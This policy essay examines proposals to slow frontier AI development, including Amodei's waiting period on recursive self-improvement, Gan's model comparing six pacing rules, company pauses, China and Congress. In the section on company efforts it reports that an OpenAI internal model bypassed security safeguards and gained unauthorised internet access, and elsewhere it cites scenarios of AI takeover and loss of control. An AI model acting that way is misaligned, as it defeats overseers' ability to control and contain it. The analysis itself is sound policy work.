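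Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. Models were too weak then to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little from them about more dangerous systems. He believes they can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and they spent that time on safety research.

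His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its own staff's, so they could report incidents and check how it trains and tests models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

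Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting other people watch is not the same as slowing down. That is true, but a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have too, and evaluators could tell it. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

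Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The law would therefore cover the period when an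 unreleased model is helping to build the next one. The general pacing measures would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei wants Congress to set a speed limit on AI by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also wants a qualified agency to be able to extend the wait, which he compares to a control rod slowing the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work so that researchers can study a new model during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on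 AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen this period over time.

### What a waiting period adds

Suppose a company takes 120 days to go from one frontier model to the next, and its researchers can make no progress until they are allowed to use the new model. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The same wait would lengthen a shorter cycle by a larger percentage.

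| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | +4% | +16% | +25% |
| 120 days | +12% | +50% | +75% |
| 60 days | +23% | +100% | +150% |
| 30 days | +47% | +200% | +300% |

If AI cut the cycle from 120 days to 60, for example, a 60-day wait would bring it back to 120. The rule would hardly affect a company that trains one frontier model a year, but it would considerably slow a runaway feedback loop.

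In practice, researchers can keep working with the previous model. If it lets them work at a fraction q of the speed they would reach with the new one, a wait of w days costs them only

(1 − q) × w days.

If q is 0.8, a 90-day wait lengthens a 120-day cycle by 18 days, or 15%, and a 14-day wait adds less than three days. The wait delays development more when each model is a much better researcher than the last, which is also when AI is most likely to speed up its own development.

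*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In its forecast, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with a model that is only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how strongly AI speeds up research, but they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The 126-day delay is about as long as AI's time horizon takes to double, which is 129 days by METR's corrected estimate.

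A company could also respond by training fewer models and making each one a bigger improvement on the last. A waiting period limits how soon a model can help with research, but not the size of the improvement.

### A model of six rules

A delay makes AI safer only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds this into an economic model in which an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. The safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

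An AI model adds risk every month it is in use, and each advance to a stronger model adds the same risk however slowly the company makes it. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, so it can increase the total risk if the company does no extra safety research.

Gan compares six rules. Four come from the AI Futures Project, whose example figures appear in the table. Gan adds the other two, the safety floor and the pause with safety research.

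| Rule | What the company must do | What a regulator must check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing for customers (70%) and published safety research (25%) | How the company classifies its computing |
| Pause, customers only | Stop capability and safety research | That no computing goes into training or improving models |
| Pause with safety research | Move computing from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety research is genuine |
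| Lag | Use only older models for capability research (nine months old) | Which model capability research uses |
| Safety floor | Move computing from customers to safety research | How the company classifies its computing |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down when the risk of catastrophe would exceed a limit (1% a month) | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Amodei's waiting period lasts two to three months. Like the other rules that restrict how a company uses its computing power, it makes the delay fairly predictable but leaves the remaining risk uncertain. A risk ceiling limits the danger, but it is unclear how long it would delay development.

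Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the risk and to delay no advance by more than a year. A year is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The scenario's other starting figures also come from that group's judgments. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it along the way.

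By the end of that period, the monthly danger without any safety research would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and it would need about 17 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company would need more than 30 months, and no rule could keep the danger under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

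The paper's main strategy is to do safety research first and develop more capable models later. In its scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves far more for safety. This strategy can keep both promises if safety research is at least 21% more productive than the minimum any rule would need. At that level, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

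In exchange, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. At the productivity Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

These results show how the rules compare under one set of assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the company does, but a company with no income from customers for two years would struggle to buy more chips. If researchers can learn little about later models by studying today's, an early pause achieves less. Waiting to pause is also risky, because a pause can't undo a danger that has already exceeded the ceiling.

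### What companies have tried

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. One of its internal models had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost". It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the pause had no obvious effect on its release dates.

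Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, where the models are harder to steal. According to The Straits Times, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

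Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale filing on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. Misleading investors in such a filing carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

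*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Researchers may still be able to use the unreleased models, so the pause slows development less than the delayed training run and the 14-day wait, which both lengthen the development cycle itself.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety measures and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is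 equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options. The measure gives different companies a common scale, but it doesn't show what a model can do after further training or with better tools.

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An audit can reveal that a company has broken a promise, but it doesn't by itself delay a training run.

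### Rival companies and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google continued to release Gemini 4 models in October and November. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay but said research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

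The obvious solution is for companies to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limits that would reduce competition. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that companies can discuss the pace of development. A broad exemption could do harm, since companies could also use meetings about safety to protect their profits.

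A legal waiting period would avoid much of this problem, because companies would all obey the same law without making a deal with each other. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards until Congress passes one, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. OpenAI also favours common standards. It says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules.

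### China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If the United States delayed its progress by 126 days and China kept the same pace, a six-month lead would shrink to about two months.

If American companies slowed down, however, China might not be able to carry on at the same speed, because its companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets.

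How a slowdown affects the American lead over China depends on what is slowed. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power or on AI-driven research to shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. If American companies merely delay releasing models, Chinese companies also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap may stay the same or even grow.

Amodei would protect the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and preventing the theft of models. These controls make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they may make China less willing to join one. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

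An agreement between the two countries would also be hard to enforce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* likens an earlier Anthropic proposal to an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Amodei compares a limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles during the Cold War, and says it is at the edge of what is possible. The satellite images that inspectors could use to count missile launchers would not show which model a company's researchers are using.

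### Incumbents and regulators

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it already leads the market. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei would give regulators the power to stop a model but doesn't explain who would control the regulators.

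The timing has added to such suspicions. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after it confidentially filed for its share sale. The second essay appeared eleven days after the shares began trading, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day it was published. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not explain the rise.

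A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a sensible rule. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leaders most and give their competitors time to catch up. Mandatory audits and risk assessments are more likely to protect incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost over more revenue. Legislators could reduce that risk by exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Le Pogam's worry about regulators is harder to answer, but courts and fixed time limits on agency orders could restrain regulators.

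### What counts as AI-driven research

A speed limit has to define the work it covers. Using a new model to make training code run faster is clearly capability research, and searching the company's servers for security flaws is clearly safety work. But a better way to understand why a model makes mistakes could help researchers make it both safer and more capable.

Anthropic decides for itself which side of the line a project falls on. Embedded evaluators could review its decisions, but they would need to see individual projects and understand them well. A ban on all internal use during the wait would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop the safety research that the wait is meant to allow.

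The words "advances the frontier" need a definition too. GPT-5 Pro, for example, took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index by less than the uncertainty in its score. A company could dispute whether such a model had to wait, or it could withhold the model's test results until it had finished using the model.

### Delayed benefits and unused time

A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits, a drawback Amodei takes seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a four-month delay in development held up a cure by the same amount, some patients would die waiting for it. Many other benefits depend more on the speed of adoption by hospitals and companies, which could continue to adopt existing models while frontier development slowed.

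The delay is worthwhile only if people use the time. Anthropic's staff transfers suggest that a company can do so quickly, but governments are slower. The 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate is less than half the time NIST took to write its voluntary guide to generative AI. An extra year or two would be enough for such a guide or a code of practice, but probably not for a European harmonised standard.

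Some supporters of a slowdown think Amodei is asking for far too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

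In Gan's terms, Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how productive safety research is. A delay of a year or two may be enough if the research works well, but if it works poorly, even a year leaves too much danger, and no American law can provide more time without risking the lead. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he holds that last belief, or how Anthropic would recognise that it was wrong.

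### The position in Congress

Amodei published his outline four weeks after the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Any speed limit would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the federal rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but would let a federal law replace state rules on subjects like deepfakes and content labels.

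Amodei has asked Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to protect America's lead over China. The bills would support a slowdown without imposing one. For now Anthropic sets its own pace, and it has said it will postpone the training run again if it is not satisfied with its safeguards by January.
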